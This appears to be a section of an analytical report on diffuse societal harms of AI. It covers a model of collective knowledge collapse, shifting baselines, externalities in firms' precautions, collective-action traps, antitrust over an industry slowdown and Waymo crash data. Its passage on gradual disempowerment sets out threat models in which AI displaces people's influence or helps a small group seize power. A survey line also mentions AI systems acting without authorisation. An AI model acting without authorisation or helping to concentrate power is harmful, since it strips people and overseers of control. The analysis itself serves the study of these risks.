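Acemoglu and his colleagues at MIT built a mathematical model of how the loss could become serious. In the model, a good decision takes both general knowledge, which everyone can share, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. An investor, for example, needs to know what a bond is and how much risk they can take. People who study the subject learn both at once and add a little to the shared knowledge. They get nothing for that contribution, because each one is too small to matter alone. AI advice tailored to the individual replaces the part of learning that did benefit the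 learner, so people study less and contribute less to what everyone knows.

The model measures shared knowledge by its precision, $X$, which is high when people's beliefs about the world are close to the truth. In simplified notation, precision passes from one cohort of people to the next like this:

$$\frac{1}{X_{\text{next}}} = \frac{1}{X + S} + \Sigma^2$$

Here $S$ is what the present cohort's learning adds, and $\Sigma^2$ is how much the world changes before the next cohort arrives. Without new contributions, people's knowledge gradually goes out of date.

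An example with invented numbers shows the timing. Suppose $\Sigma^2$ is 0.1 and each cohort before AI contributes 1. AI then raises people's chance of judging their own circumstances correctly from 70 to 95 per cent, but reduces studying so much that each cohort contributes only 0.05. In the model, the chance of being right about general matters is the chance that a normally distributed error with variance $1/X$ is smaller than 1. If a decision succeeds only when both parts are right, the results are as follows.

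| Cohort | Precision of shared knowledge | Right about general matters | Right about own circumstances | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2.70 | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| First with AI | 2.70 | 90% | 95% | 85% |
| Three cohorts later | 1.57 | 79% | 95% | 75% |
| Ten cohorts later | 0.92 | 66% | 95% | 63% |
| Long run | 0.68 | 59% | 95% | 56% |

The first cohort to use AI gets its full benefit and inherits everything earlier cohorts learned. Each of the first ten cohorts makes better decisions than people did before AI, but from the second onwards, each does worse than the one before it. For a very long time, anyone who asks whether AI has helped will find that it has. By the time that changes, nobody alive will have contributed much to the stock of knowledge.

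The outcome also depends on how much learning falls. If contributions fell only by half, the rate of good decisions would settle at 80 per cent, and AI would leave everyone permanently better off.

In the example, the amount people learn is fixed, but in the model they choose it. Studying their own circumstances is less useful when general knowledge is poor, so when knowledge is lost, they learn even less. Acemoglu and colleagues show that whether shared knowledge can then vanish depends on how steeply the cost of effort rises, represented by a number $\alpha$. When shared knowledge is scarce, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to $X^2$, and the effort people choose to make is proportional to $X^{1/(2(\alpha-1))}$.

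Suppose a shock halves the remaining knowledge, so that a quarter of the earlier effort would maintain it. If $\alpha$ is 1.5, people halve their effort, which is more than enough, and knowledge recovers. If $\alpha$ is about 1.17, they cut their effort to an eighth, and knowledge keeps falling. The dividing line is 1.25, where a 1 per cent fall in the reward for learning reduces effort by about 4 per cent. Below 1.25, a society can settle at either a high level of knowledge or none, and once AI advice passes a certain accuracy, collapse is the only possible outcome. Whether people's learning is that sensitive is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between fields such as medicine and cookery.

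The collapse also relies on strong assumptions. Personal advice is worthless in the model without general knowledge, and in the basic version AI adds no general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues mention that AI has helped scientists design new proteins. They show that if AI generates some knowledge without human effort, the stock of knowledge no longer falls to zero, though the same forces still operate unless AI is a perfect substitute for human learning. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that every cohort in the model is identical and that generations never overlap, so no older person can pass on what they know. Kallel concludes that catastrophe is not guaranteed and that the remedy is to pool validated human knowledge better, which always makes people better off in the model.

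In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues model what happens when a single global AI system replaces many specialised ones, each trained on local or topical data. They find that the change makes people's long-run beliefs less accurate on at least one subject. If most people got their answers from one company's chatbot, errors on some subjects could therefore persist even if the company had no wish to mislead anyone.

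### When the standard of comparison moves

People might still notice a slow decline if they remembered how things used to be, but research on weather suggests that they forget within a few years. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week of the year, they compared the temperature with the 1981 to 1990 average and counted the posts that mentioned the weather.

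People commented more when the weather was unusual for the place and season. But after about five years of unusually cold winter weeks, equally severe cold no longer drew extra comment. The pattern implied that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the period two to four years earlier. Researchers call this a shifting baseline.

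Moore and colleagues then checked whether people had stopped remarking on the weather because they had adapted to it. They measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure.

The effect of a shifting baseline on a steady trend is easy to calculate. If conditions worsen by $r$ a year, and people compare the present with the average of the period from two to eight years ago, then

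$$\text{change people notice} = 5r$$

whatever the total change has been. With warming of 0.04 °C a year, people would always feel that it was about 0.2 °C warmer than usual, even after 50 years and 2 °C of warming. Under a scenario of high emissions, Moore and colleagues projected that the average American would find 26 per cent of this century's years cooler than expected.

The evidence is firmer for cold than for heat, and heat matters more for climate change. The results for heat came from humid places and were less precise. Adding drier places made them weaker. Twitter users also differ from the general public, and someone can stop posting about the weather while remaining worried about the climate.

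It is only a guess that people's sense of normal adjusts as quickly for news or government as it does for weather. If it does, the formula implies that people would miss a slow decline much more easily than a fast one. AI use has spread quickly, which may be one reason so many people say it is developing too fast. Its slower consequences, such as a gradual fall in the number of people who can check a claim for themselves, would be easier to miss. Scientists can also use thermometer records to look up the weather of 1981 after everyone else has forgotten it, but few comparable records exist for how well informed a society is.

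### Losing influence without an event

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that AI could take power from most people without anyone seizing it. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can withhold their cooperation. Voting and consumer choice also keep institutions responsive, but Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen it absent.

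If AI systems can do the work more cheaply than people, competition pushes companies and governments to use them, because those that hold back lose ground. As institutions come to need people less, they have less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. One institution also cannot easily correct another. For example, if people lose their wages and the government supports them from taxes on AI companies, they come to rely on a government that no longer needs them.

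Power could become concentrated in this way without a plot, or an AI system that disobeys its instructions. The change may also be hard to see, because people could be getting richer. In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Suppose that total pay now grows by 2 per cent a year after inflation while AI makes the whole economy grow by 10 per cent. After 20 years, pay would be 49 per cent higher, but its share of national income would have fallen from 60 to 13 per cent. Families would see their pay rise throughout, and the economy's much smaller dependence on their work would be visible only in the national accounts.

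In other accounts, a small group takes power deliberately, and the argument about governments suggests how AI could help. Even totalitarian rulers have needed people to staff their police and armies, and those people can refuse orders or join a revolt. A leader with automated surveillance and weapons would need far fewer of them. A coup has a date and a culprit, but the preparations might consist of many purchases, each defensible on grounds of cost or national security. Together, those purchases would remove a safeguard that most citizens had never had to use.

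Epistemic degradation and concentration of power may have no identifiable victims until they pass some threshold. A person whose vote matters slightly less this year than last has suffered nothing that a court or a newspaper could recognise. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as an accumulation of smaller disruptions, caused by no single agent, that weakens society until a critical event brings catastrophe. If officials handle an epidemic badly because reliable expertise has declined over 20 years, an inquiry can date the deaths and blame the officials, but it will not establish when the expertise was lost or who was responsible for losing it.

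One objection to these arguments is that people might keep their influence through votes, share ownership or regulation even if their labour became less valuable. *Gradual Disempowerment* answers this partly with historical examples, such as the English landowners who lost power to industrialists despite their great initial wealth. But the landowners lost power to other people, so the parallel with machines is loose. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The argument also requires AI to replace people in most kinds of work, not just make them more productive.

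### What AI users see and miss

If these harms are hard to notice, people who use AI should be better at naming the faults they encounter themselves than the effects on everyone else. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 people in the United States, 93 per cent of whom used generative AI. Each person read one of 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot, such as one in which a user asks it for a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy. Half described only the task, and participants who read these had to suggest what might go wrong.

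Participants mostly suggested errors that a user could see on the screen. Poor or unsatisfactory output came up in 27.8 per cent of answers and invented information in 26.7 per cent. They rarely mentioned problems that arise earlier, when companies collect data or decide what to tell the public about a model's limits. Li and colleagues conclude that people are more attuned to failures they experience directly.

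But participants did recognise effects on society. When Li and colleagues asked them about AI's impact in general, before showing them a scenario, they mentioned harms including job losses (12.8 per cent), damage to the environment (11.6 per cent) and loss of creativity or critical thinking (10.4 per cent). The last of these is close to epistemic degradation. Nearly 43 per cent of the answers, though, contained only positive views. The scenarios also steered people towards visible errors, because most scenarios cast the participant as the user.

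Li and colleagues left AI's resource demands out of their scenarios because these usually do not show up in a single incident of use. That was sensible for their survey, but any method that collects incidents will miss harms that do not occur as distinct incidents. AI accident databases and newspapers have the same limitation.

The participants came from a paid survey site and used AI much more than the public does. Non-users raised data collection more often, so the survey may understate how many Americans think about it.

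### Whether thin evidence justifies low priority

The simplest explanation for why people give these harms little weight is that the evidence for them is thin. Judged by expected harm, this is a good reason. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that AI is seriously degrading public knowledge should give that harm a tenth of the weight it would deserve if it were certain. A voter who discounts a frightening argument because it comes without data may be weighing the evidence better than the person making the argument.

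How far the objection succeeds depends on the claim.

| Claim | Kind of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared AI ideas make stories more alike | Measured in an experiment | Other ways of using AI preserve variety |
| People post less on public question-and-answer sites | Measured | The lost posts may have had little value |
| Less learning could make shared knowledge collapse | Modelled | It depends on how sensitive learning is to its rewards |
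| Institutions that need people less will serve them less | Conjecture, with historical parallels | No society has yet made the change |
| A small group could use AI to seize and keep power | Conjecture | It needs very capable and obedient AI |

The objection is strong against anyone who treats knowledge collapse or disempowerment as an established trend, but weaker against those who want to measure whether there is one, because the burden of measuring is small compared with the possible harm.

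People who worry about diffuse harms can correctly reply that such harms by their nature leave little evidence, so a lack of evidence proves little. However, the same argument could equally defend a claim about an imaginary harm. The difficulty of seeing a decline can explain why nobody has reported one, but it doesn't make a decline more likely. An indicator that could show either a decline or the absence of one would help.

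To measure epistemic degradation, researchers could give a random sample of 10,000 adults the same kinds of task every year, such as finding out whether their tap water is safe or whether a politician really made a certain remark. People would use whatever tools they normally use, including AI, so the scores would reflect its benefits as well as its harms. A rising score would be evidence against epistemic degradation. Researchers could also compare how accurately chatbots answer questions about old and recent developments. In the model, knowledge fails because the world changes and too few people add what is new, so answers about recent developments should get worse first.

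To measure power, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money these systems spend without supervision. Workers' share of national income has a long record that provides a fixed baseline, but it can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Political influence is harder to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using the complexity of legislation to gauge how well people can follow what their government does, but laws were growing longer well before AI could draft them.

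An indicator's designers also need to set a warning threshold in advance, such as a fall of 5 points in the workers' share within five years. Otherwise each year's figure will look much like the last, and readers will get used to the changes as Twitter users did to the weather.

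## Why firms and individual users do too little about shared harms

Even if an indicator showed exactly how much AI was eroding public knowledge each year, companies and individuals might still do very little about it. Each would bear the full burden of its own precautions but receive only a small part of the benefit.

### A firm that bears 5 per cent of the harm

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one deciding. Take a company whose chatbot gives some false answers, and which could prevent some of the resulting harm by checking answers against reliable sources. Let $x$ be the amount of prevention, and let each unit spare society harm worth $b$. The first precautions are cheap and later ones cost more, so let the total cost be $kx^2/2$, which means that a little more prevention always costs $kx$ per unit. Society does best if the company keeps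 adding prevention until the cost of the next unit equals the harm it avoids, $kx = b$, which gives

$$x_{\text{society}} = \frac{b}{k}$$

But the company bears only a share $s$ of the harm, for example through lost customers or compensation. It gains $sb$ from each unit, so it stops earlier:

$$x_{\text{firm}} = \frac{sb}{k}$$

If $s$ is 5 per cent, the company does 5 per cent of what society would want. Its discount ratio also equals $s$, even though it knows exactly how bad the harm is.

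Suppose $b$ is 1 million dollars and $k$ is 10,000 dollars. The best level of prevention for society is then 100 units, which would cost 50 million dollars and avoid 100 million dollars of harm. The company stops at five units, which cost it 125,000 dollars, because a sixth would cost 55,000 dollars and reduce its own losses by only 50,000, even though it would spare the public 1 million.

The company takes only 5 per cent of the ideal amount of precaution, but this yields nearly 10 per cent of the possible net gain to society, because the company takes the cheapest precautions first. Its five units produce a net gain of about 4.9 million dollars out of a possible 50 million. The 5 per cent figure depends on how fast costs rise. If they rose with the cube of $x$ instead of the square, the company would take 22 per cent of the ideal amount. If they rose with $x$ to the power 1.5, it would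 take a quarter of 1 per cent.

Misjudging the harm makes the problem worse, but correcting the mistake solves little of it. A company that underestimated the harm by half would do 2.5 per cent of what would be best for society. Correcting its estimate would raise that only to 5 per cent.

### When restraint costs customers

Precautions can also make a product slower or less willing to answer, and some customers will leave for a rival. If each unit of prevention loses the company $c$ in profit this way, it chooses

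$$x = \frac{sb - c}{k}$$

or nothing at all if $c$ is larger than $sb$. In the example, $sb$ is 50,000 dollars, so a loss of 50,000 dollars in profit per unit is enough to stop the company from taking any precautions. Society as a whole loses much less than that from the customers' move, since the rival gains what the company loses. But if the rival takes no precautions, the harm simply moves with the customers.

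If every company took the same precaution at once, customers couldn't switch to one that hadn't, and $c$ would disappear. An agreement could also raise $s$. Suppose four companies train their models on the same public writing, and each bears 5 per cent of the damage that any of them does to it. Each company acting alone gives the damage a weight of 5 per cent, while the four acting together would give it 20 per cent, which still leaves out most of the harm.

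### What one vote is worth

Citizens have a similar reason to neglect shared harms. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that voters have little incentive to inform themselves, because a single vote almost never decides an election. Economists call this rational ignorance.

Suppose a law would save 50 million people an expected 2 dollars each, and a voter has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding whether it passes. If the voter counts only their own 2 dollars, the vote is worth 0.00002 cents to them, too little for anyone to spend an evening reading about the law.

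A voter who cares about everyone equally has a much stronger reason to learn about an issue than a purely self-interested one. For that voter, a one-in-ten-million chance of saving the public 100 million dollars is worth 10 dollars. If the voter gives strangers a tenth of the weight they give themselves, it is worth about 1 dollar. Americans worry more about what AI will do to society than to themselves, so many of them probably think of others when they vote, and self-interest alone explains their behaviour poorly.

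Mistakes about numbers also start to matter here. A generous voter who weighs 50 million people by the square root of their number will value the whole saving at about 14,000 dollars and the vote at about a seventh of a cent. Misjudging the total may be the main problem for a voter who wants to do good, but it is a secondary problem for a company that bears 5 per cent of the harm.

### Students who would pay for everyone to leave

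Users of a product can be stuck even when they all want the same thing. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) showed this for TikTok and Instagram with real money at stake. The study had more than 1,000 participants, all American college students, according to a later summary by Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth (2026).

Students in a study described in Brookings' *Product market traps in social media* would pay an average of 55 dollars for four weeks of TikTok, but only 39 dollars if fewer people on their campus used it. When asked how much they would need to be paid to switch TikTok off for the whole campus, themselves included, they were instead willing to pay an average of 24 dollars to make it happen.

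Compared with a campus where everyone uses TikTok, a student loses 55 dollars by being the only one to quit and gains 24 dollars if everyone quits. These amounts are consistent, and together they imply that being the only student without TikTok is 79 dollars worse than being on a campus where no one has it. An economist who looked only at what users pay would count the 55 dollars as a benefit of TikTok and miss the 79-dollar loss from being the only student without it.

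The average student would pay 24 dollars to have TikTok gone for four weeks for themselves and their classmates, but would not delete it alone. Handel and colleagues identify the fear of missing out as a key reason. Some students may also have wanted it gone for their classmates' sake, and the 24 dollars does not separate that motive from their own relief.

### Parents who would ban what they buy

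The closest equivalent for AI concerns homework. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) ran two main experiments with 1,992 parents of teenagers, the first in the United States and the second also in Britain and Canada. Parents said how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child. One in every 100 participants received either the subscription or cash. A random draw set the cash amount, and parents got the subscription only if they had valued it above that amount, so they had no reason to misstate its value.

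Each parent said what they would pay if 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of other teenagers used AI. The amount rose by 1.83 dollars for every additional 10 percentage points. Between 20 and 80 per cent, it rose by about 11 dollars, or more than 60 per cent.

The researchers also told a random half of the parents about a field experiment in which high school students who had used GPT scored nearly 20 per cent lower in quantitative reasoning once they lost access to it. On average, these parents had expected AI to improve such skills, but afterwards they expected it to harm them. In the first experiment, 57 per cent of them said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44 per cent of the other parents. But they would pay practically the same for the subscription as the other parents.

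Some parents who favoured a ban explained why they still let their child use AI. About a fifth of them said that children who did not use it would fall behind, which was the most common reason.

Further experiments tested whether the parents had instead taken other people's use as a sign that AI works. Telling parents that AI was more popular did not improve their opinion of its quality or make them more opposed to a ban.

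The evidence for a trap is weaker here than for TikTok. Students made choices about switching the platform off with real money at stake, whereas parents answered a yes-or-no question with none. Only half of those who started the survey passed a test of how the payment worked, and the researchers excluded the rest. The warning also reduced demand somewhat more when parents read nothing about AI's short-term benefits. Still, the warning changed beliefs and policy preferences but barely changed purchases, as the externality model predicts. A family that refused would put its own child at a disadvantage without changing anyone else's schooling.

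Bursztyn and colleagues suspect that companies are in a similar race, and may build data centres that will not pay off because they fear being left behind. This is conjecture, but business surveys offer some support. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60 per cent of respondents to a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey expected their organisation to invest more in AI over the next year, while only 37 per cent said AI had contributed anything to operating profit. Companies might also be investing for later profits, which would be sensible.

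### The risks companies work on

If companies respond mainly to the harm they bear themselves, they should work hardest on the risks that affect them directly. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025) reports a survey of 1,993 people in 105 countries, in which the 1,753 whose organisations regularly used AI said which AI risks their organisation was working to reduce.

A second source is companies' annual reports, in which UK law requires larger companies to describe their main risks. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to sort every passage about AI in 9,821 reports by UK listed companies. The table compares the 2025 figures from both sources, whose categories match only roughly.

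| Risk | Organisations working to reduce it | UK annual reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and system failures | 54% | 24.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 51% | 25.7% |
| Breaking regulations | 43% | 20.5% |
| Damage to reputation | 27% | 15.9% |
| Effects on workers | 14% | 8.5% |
| Environmental damage | 10% | 2.9% |
| National security | 10% | 2.7% |

The top four rows describe losses to the company itself, while the bottom three describe mostly losses to other people. No more than 5 per cent of organisations in the McKinsey survey were working on political stability, the category closest to concentration of power.

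Privacy and intellectual property, both at 38 per cent, complicate the picture because these harms fall on outsiders, as does unfair treatment, at 21 per cent. The gap fits what Allmendinger and colleagues suggested about disclosure, that companies respond to harms whose victims can hold them to account.

Some of this has an innocent explanation. Most of these organisations use AI but do not develop it, and a retailer that plans its deliveries with AI has little influence on political stability. The survey also counts organisations without measuring how much they spend or how much harm they cause. Its results fit the model, but they can't be used to estimate $s$.

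A company can gain from cutting jobs even when the cuts harm others. In the 2025 survey, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce by at least 3 per cent within a year, more than twice the share whose organisations were working to address displacement. But a year later, only 14 per cent told Tinkoff and colleagues that AI had contributed to a reduction, so the harm was smaller than companies had expected.

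In the same 2026 survey of 1,719 people, the 6 per cent of respondents whose organisations profited most from AI reported working on more risks than others did. The gap was especially large for attacks that use AI to exploit technical weaknesses and for AI systems that act without authorisation, both of which threaten the company first.

But companies also neglect risks to themselves, which externalities cannot explain. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organisations, of which 74 per cent called inaccuracy a highly relevant risk and 72 per cent said the same of cybersecurity. Yet for nearly every type of risk, fewer organisations were taking action than considered it relevant. Nearly 60 per cent blamed a lack of knowledge and training.

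McKinsey, which sells advice on adopting AI and managing its risks, ran all three surveys. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) gives similar numbers, with 64 per cent of respondents concerned about inaccuracy, 63 per cent about regulatory compliance and 60 per cent about cybersecurity, but these also come from a McKinsey survey. The studies of company reports are a better check because their researchers are independent of McKinsey and the companies.

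### What companies write about risk

Many more companies now mention AI risk, but most say little about it. Jaworski and Sutton found that the share of UK reports mentioning it rose from 2.8 per cent in 2020 to 41.2 per cent in 2025. Only 4.3 per cent of the 2025 reports were mostly substantive, meaning that they described a specific mechanism and the company's response. One example of a substantive statement in the paper is that a company has set aside 5 million pounds to bring three high-risk systems into line with the EU's AI Act. A sentence saying that AI is evolving rapidly and may affect the business would not count. Only seven reports in the whole collection disclosed a harm that AI had already caused.

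Mentions of misinformation and deepfakes rose from a single report in 2020 to 10.4 per cent of reports in 2025. Some of these companies were probably worried about their own losses rather than epistemic degradation, because fraudsters also use deepfakes to impersonate executives and steal from companies. The model's labels for the type of risk a passage described often differed from a human reader's, so small differences between categories mean little.

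American filings show the same pattern. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 30,000 annual filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The share of companies that mentioned AI risk rose from 4 per cent for 2020 to 43 per cent for 2024. The researchers then read 444 sentences on risk from 50 companies and found mostly legal and competitive risks. They also report growing attention to what they call societal risks, but their examples are cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI systems, which also cost companies money.

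Companies are legally required to disclose only the risks that matter to investors, so their filings are weaker evidence of neglect than surveys of what they do. Filings can also change when the rules do. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite earlier research showing that companies often under-reported climate risks until regulators stepped in.

### What a lawsuit needs

Courts could in principle raise $s$ by making companies pay for the harm they cause. In practice, a lawsuit needs a plaintiff, proof of cause and damage that a court can measure, and diffuse harms tend to lack all of them. The share of harm that lawsuits send back to a company is roughly

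$$s = P(\text{someone sues}) \times P(\text{they prove the cause}) \times \text{share of the damage the court can measure}$$

If a named person loses a million dollars, the chance of a suit might be 80 per cent and the chance of proving the cause 50 per cent, and the court might be able to measure the whole loss. Then $s$ is 0.4. For a slow decline in public knowledge, generous guesses might be 10 per cent for each chance and 20 per cent for the share of the loss the court can measure, which gives 0.002. By the earlier formula, the company would do 40 per cent of the ideal prevention for the first harm and 0.2 per cent for the second. These figures are invented, but any plausible ones would leave a large gap.

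The first obstacle to suing over a shared harm is finding someone who can bring the case. US federal courts require an injury that is concrete and particular to the person suing, and they turn away grievances that all citizens share. The parents who sued chatbot companies over their children's deaths met this requirement easily, but a voter whose only complaint is that AI has made the country's news worse does not.

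Cause is hard to prove when many companies contribute to the same harm, though courts have sometimes allowed claims anyway. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California let women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy seek damages from its makers in proportion to their market shares, because the women could not know whose pills their mothers had taken. But each of those women had an injury that doctors had linked to the drug, while someone who believes one more false story than they otherwise would has no comparable injury.

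A class action can pool small losses, but only if records show who lost what and a court can put a price on each loss.

Governments can also sue over shared harms. In 1998 the largest American tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states more than 200 billion dollars over 25 years, after states sued for the cost of treating sick smokers. The harm was spread over millions of people, and no one could say which of them would have fallen ill anyway, but the states had hospital bills as evidence of their costs. AI's effects on public knowledge produce no such bills, although an annual test of how well people tell true reports from false ones might be a first step towards evidence that a state could use in court.

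### The dispute over slowing down together

In September 2026 the leading AI companies faced the same asymmetry from the other side. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published an essay urging the industry to slow AI development together for safety. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded publicly in agreement the same day.

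In the model's terms, Amodei wanted to remove $c$, the customers a company loses by being careful alone. In July, high-ranking employees of several AI companies had signed a statement describing the problem. They cited "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Vanderpool, 2026).

US antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade, but any company may slow down on its own. Amodei therefore asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

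Six days after the essay, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind all four products in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They argued that the rivals had agreed that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce", which would make their subscriptions worth less. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's and Altman's remarks about a waiver.

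Unlike a victim of epistemic degradation, these plaintiffs can show receipts, name the companies and point to the date of the alleged agreement. They may still lose, because they must show that the public statements amounted to an agreement, and a court may find it hard to estimate the value of improvements that never came. Even so, they can bring a case, while no subscriber or citizen could bring a matching lawsuit against a company for developing AI too fast, because the benefit of restraint is spread over everyone.

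The law has good reasons to distrust private agreements, even those justified on safety grounds, because any cartel can claim to protect somebody. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The association argued that cheap engineering endangered the public, but the court refused to accept the dangers of competition as a defence. Four AI companies that agreed on a pace would choose one that suited them, and in the example above they would count only 20 per cent of the harm.

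Nick Rowley, the subscribers' lawyer, said that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. His clients do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). So both sides could accept a government limit, but they disagree about whether companies may set one among themselves while the government does nothing.

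A law that binds every company would remove $c$ just as an agreement would, and a government can count the whole harm instead of a fifth of it. The government would still have to estimate the harm, and developers in other countries might carry on as before. Legislators would also have to act on an issue that hardly any voters put first. Amodei's waiver requires less of Congress, which is its main attraction, but it leaves the decisions to companies whose customers and competitors have no say in them.

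### What makes companies do more

Companies do not ignore shared harms altogether, and several things push $s$ upwards.

Reputation is the most familiar incentive for responsible AI practices. In the 2026 trust survey, organisations reported improvements in customer trust, efficiency and business results from these practices more often than negative outcomes. Those that spent at least 25 million dollars on them were also far more likely to credit AI with over 5 per cent of their operating profit. McKinsey concludes that this spending creates value, but organisations that can spend this much are probably large and already use AI heavily, which could explain the profits just as well.

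Reputation gives companies the most reason to prevent harm when customers can tell whose product caused it. The hostility to data centres in the 2026 ballot measures was directed at the whole industry, so a company gained little by being careful. The industry's reputation is therefore a shared good, and each company can leave the others to protect it.

Insurers can encourage a company to take precautions it would otherwise skip, by charging more to cover carelessly made products or refusing to cover them. But liability insurance pays for what the company might owe in court, so insurers have little reason to care about harms that never lead to a lawsuit.

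Pressure from staff may be more effective. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, and a company that alienates them cannot easily replace them. They also care about harms that cost their employer nothing. The July statement suggests that this pressure has limits, because the employees who signed it asked the government to act and described a race that no single company could leave. Even so, two months later the companies' leaders were talking in public about slowing down.

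Finally, some companies are large enough to bear much of the harm they do. A company that bore 30 per cent of the harm would do 30 per cent of the ideal amount of prevention and achieve 51 per cent of the possible net gain. AI developers train their models on public writing, so if programmers stop posting answers online, the developers eventually lose a source of new knowledge too. A larger developer bears more of that loss. Large pension funds are in a similar position, because they own shares in almost every company and lose money when one company damages the others.

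Relying on large firms to reduce the harms of AI has a drawback, though. The company with the most reason to protect public knowledge would be one that most people relied on for answers, but it would also hold the kind of power that worries people about AI.

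## Why benefits spread across many people are undervalued

Externalities can also be benefits. When a driverless car avoids a cyclist whom a tired human driver would have hit, the cyclist gains a great deal without paying for it or finding out. People may discount gains like this for the same reasons they discount diffuse harms. Driverless cars are a good test of this because there are figures for the crashes they avoid.

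### Crashes that did not happen

By the end of June 2026, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles in and around five American cities. Waymo reports that they were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, Waymo's cars had about 180 such crashes, 841 fewer than human drivers would have had. They also had 95 per cent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, a difference of 55 crashes.

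Nobody can list the people who avoided an injury crash because a Waymo replaced a human-driven car. Even a passenger gains too little to notice, since a five-mile ride in a Waymo instead of an average car lowers the chance of an injury crash by about one in 65,000.

By contrast, the people killed by driverless cars can be identified. In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. About 37,000 people died on American roads that year, but *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) notes that no other crash received nearly as much attention. It also cites polls in which the share of Americans afraid to ride in a driverless car rose from 63 per cent in late 2017 to 73 per cent in April 2018. Experiments on named victims have replicated badly, so the novelty of the crash may explain the reaction better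 than sympathy for Herzberg does.

In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and that another had tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says the Highway 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries. The company then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that Waymo had already been forced to halt freeway rides in California once that year.

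The 841 avoided crashes come from a Waymo comparison that covers only surface streets, so they do not show how safe the cars are at freeway speeds. The department also said that cars had kept entering construction zones after Waymo took corrective action. The few incidents caused no injuries, but a car that drives into a closure at speed could kill several workers, and near misses are evidence of that danger. The order still let Waymo operate on city streets, where its record is good.

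The size of Waymo's safety advantage depends partly on how the company counts crashes. Police have no record of about a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for them. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink to 74 per cent, or roughly 510 fewer crashes. The estimate also assumes that people would otherwise have travelled the same distance in ordinary cars, although robotaxis drive some miles empty and some passengers would have taken a bus.

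The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison from federal crash reports. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 81 per cent in injury crashes over about 50 million miles, compared with human drivers. For all crashes that a person would typically report to the police, the reduction was 68 per cent overall but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. IIHS had to judge which crashes a person would have reported, and it relied on Waymo for the mileage. Even so, its injury result agrees with Waymo's, which makes it unlikely that Waymo's method created the result.

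Neither comparison provides much evidence about deaths, because few would be expected over the distance Waymo has covered. At the national rate of about 37,000 deaths in 3.2 trillion miles, there would have been about three with human drivers. Quartz (2026) also reports that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

### How much safer people want the cars to be

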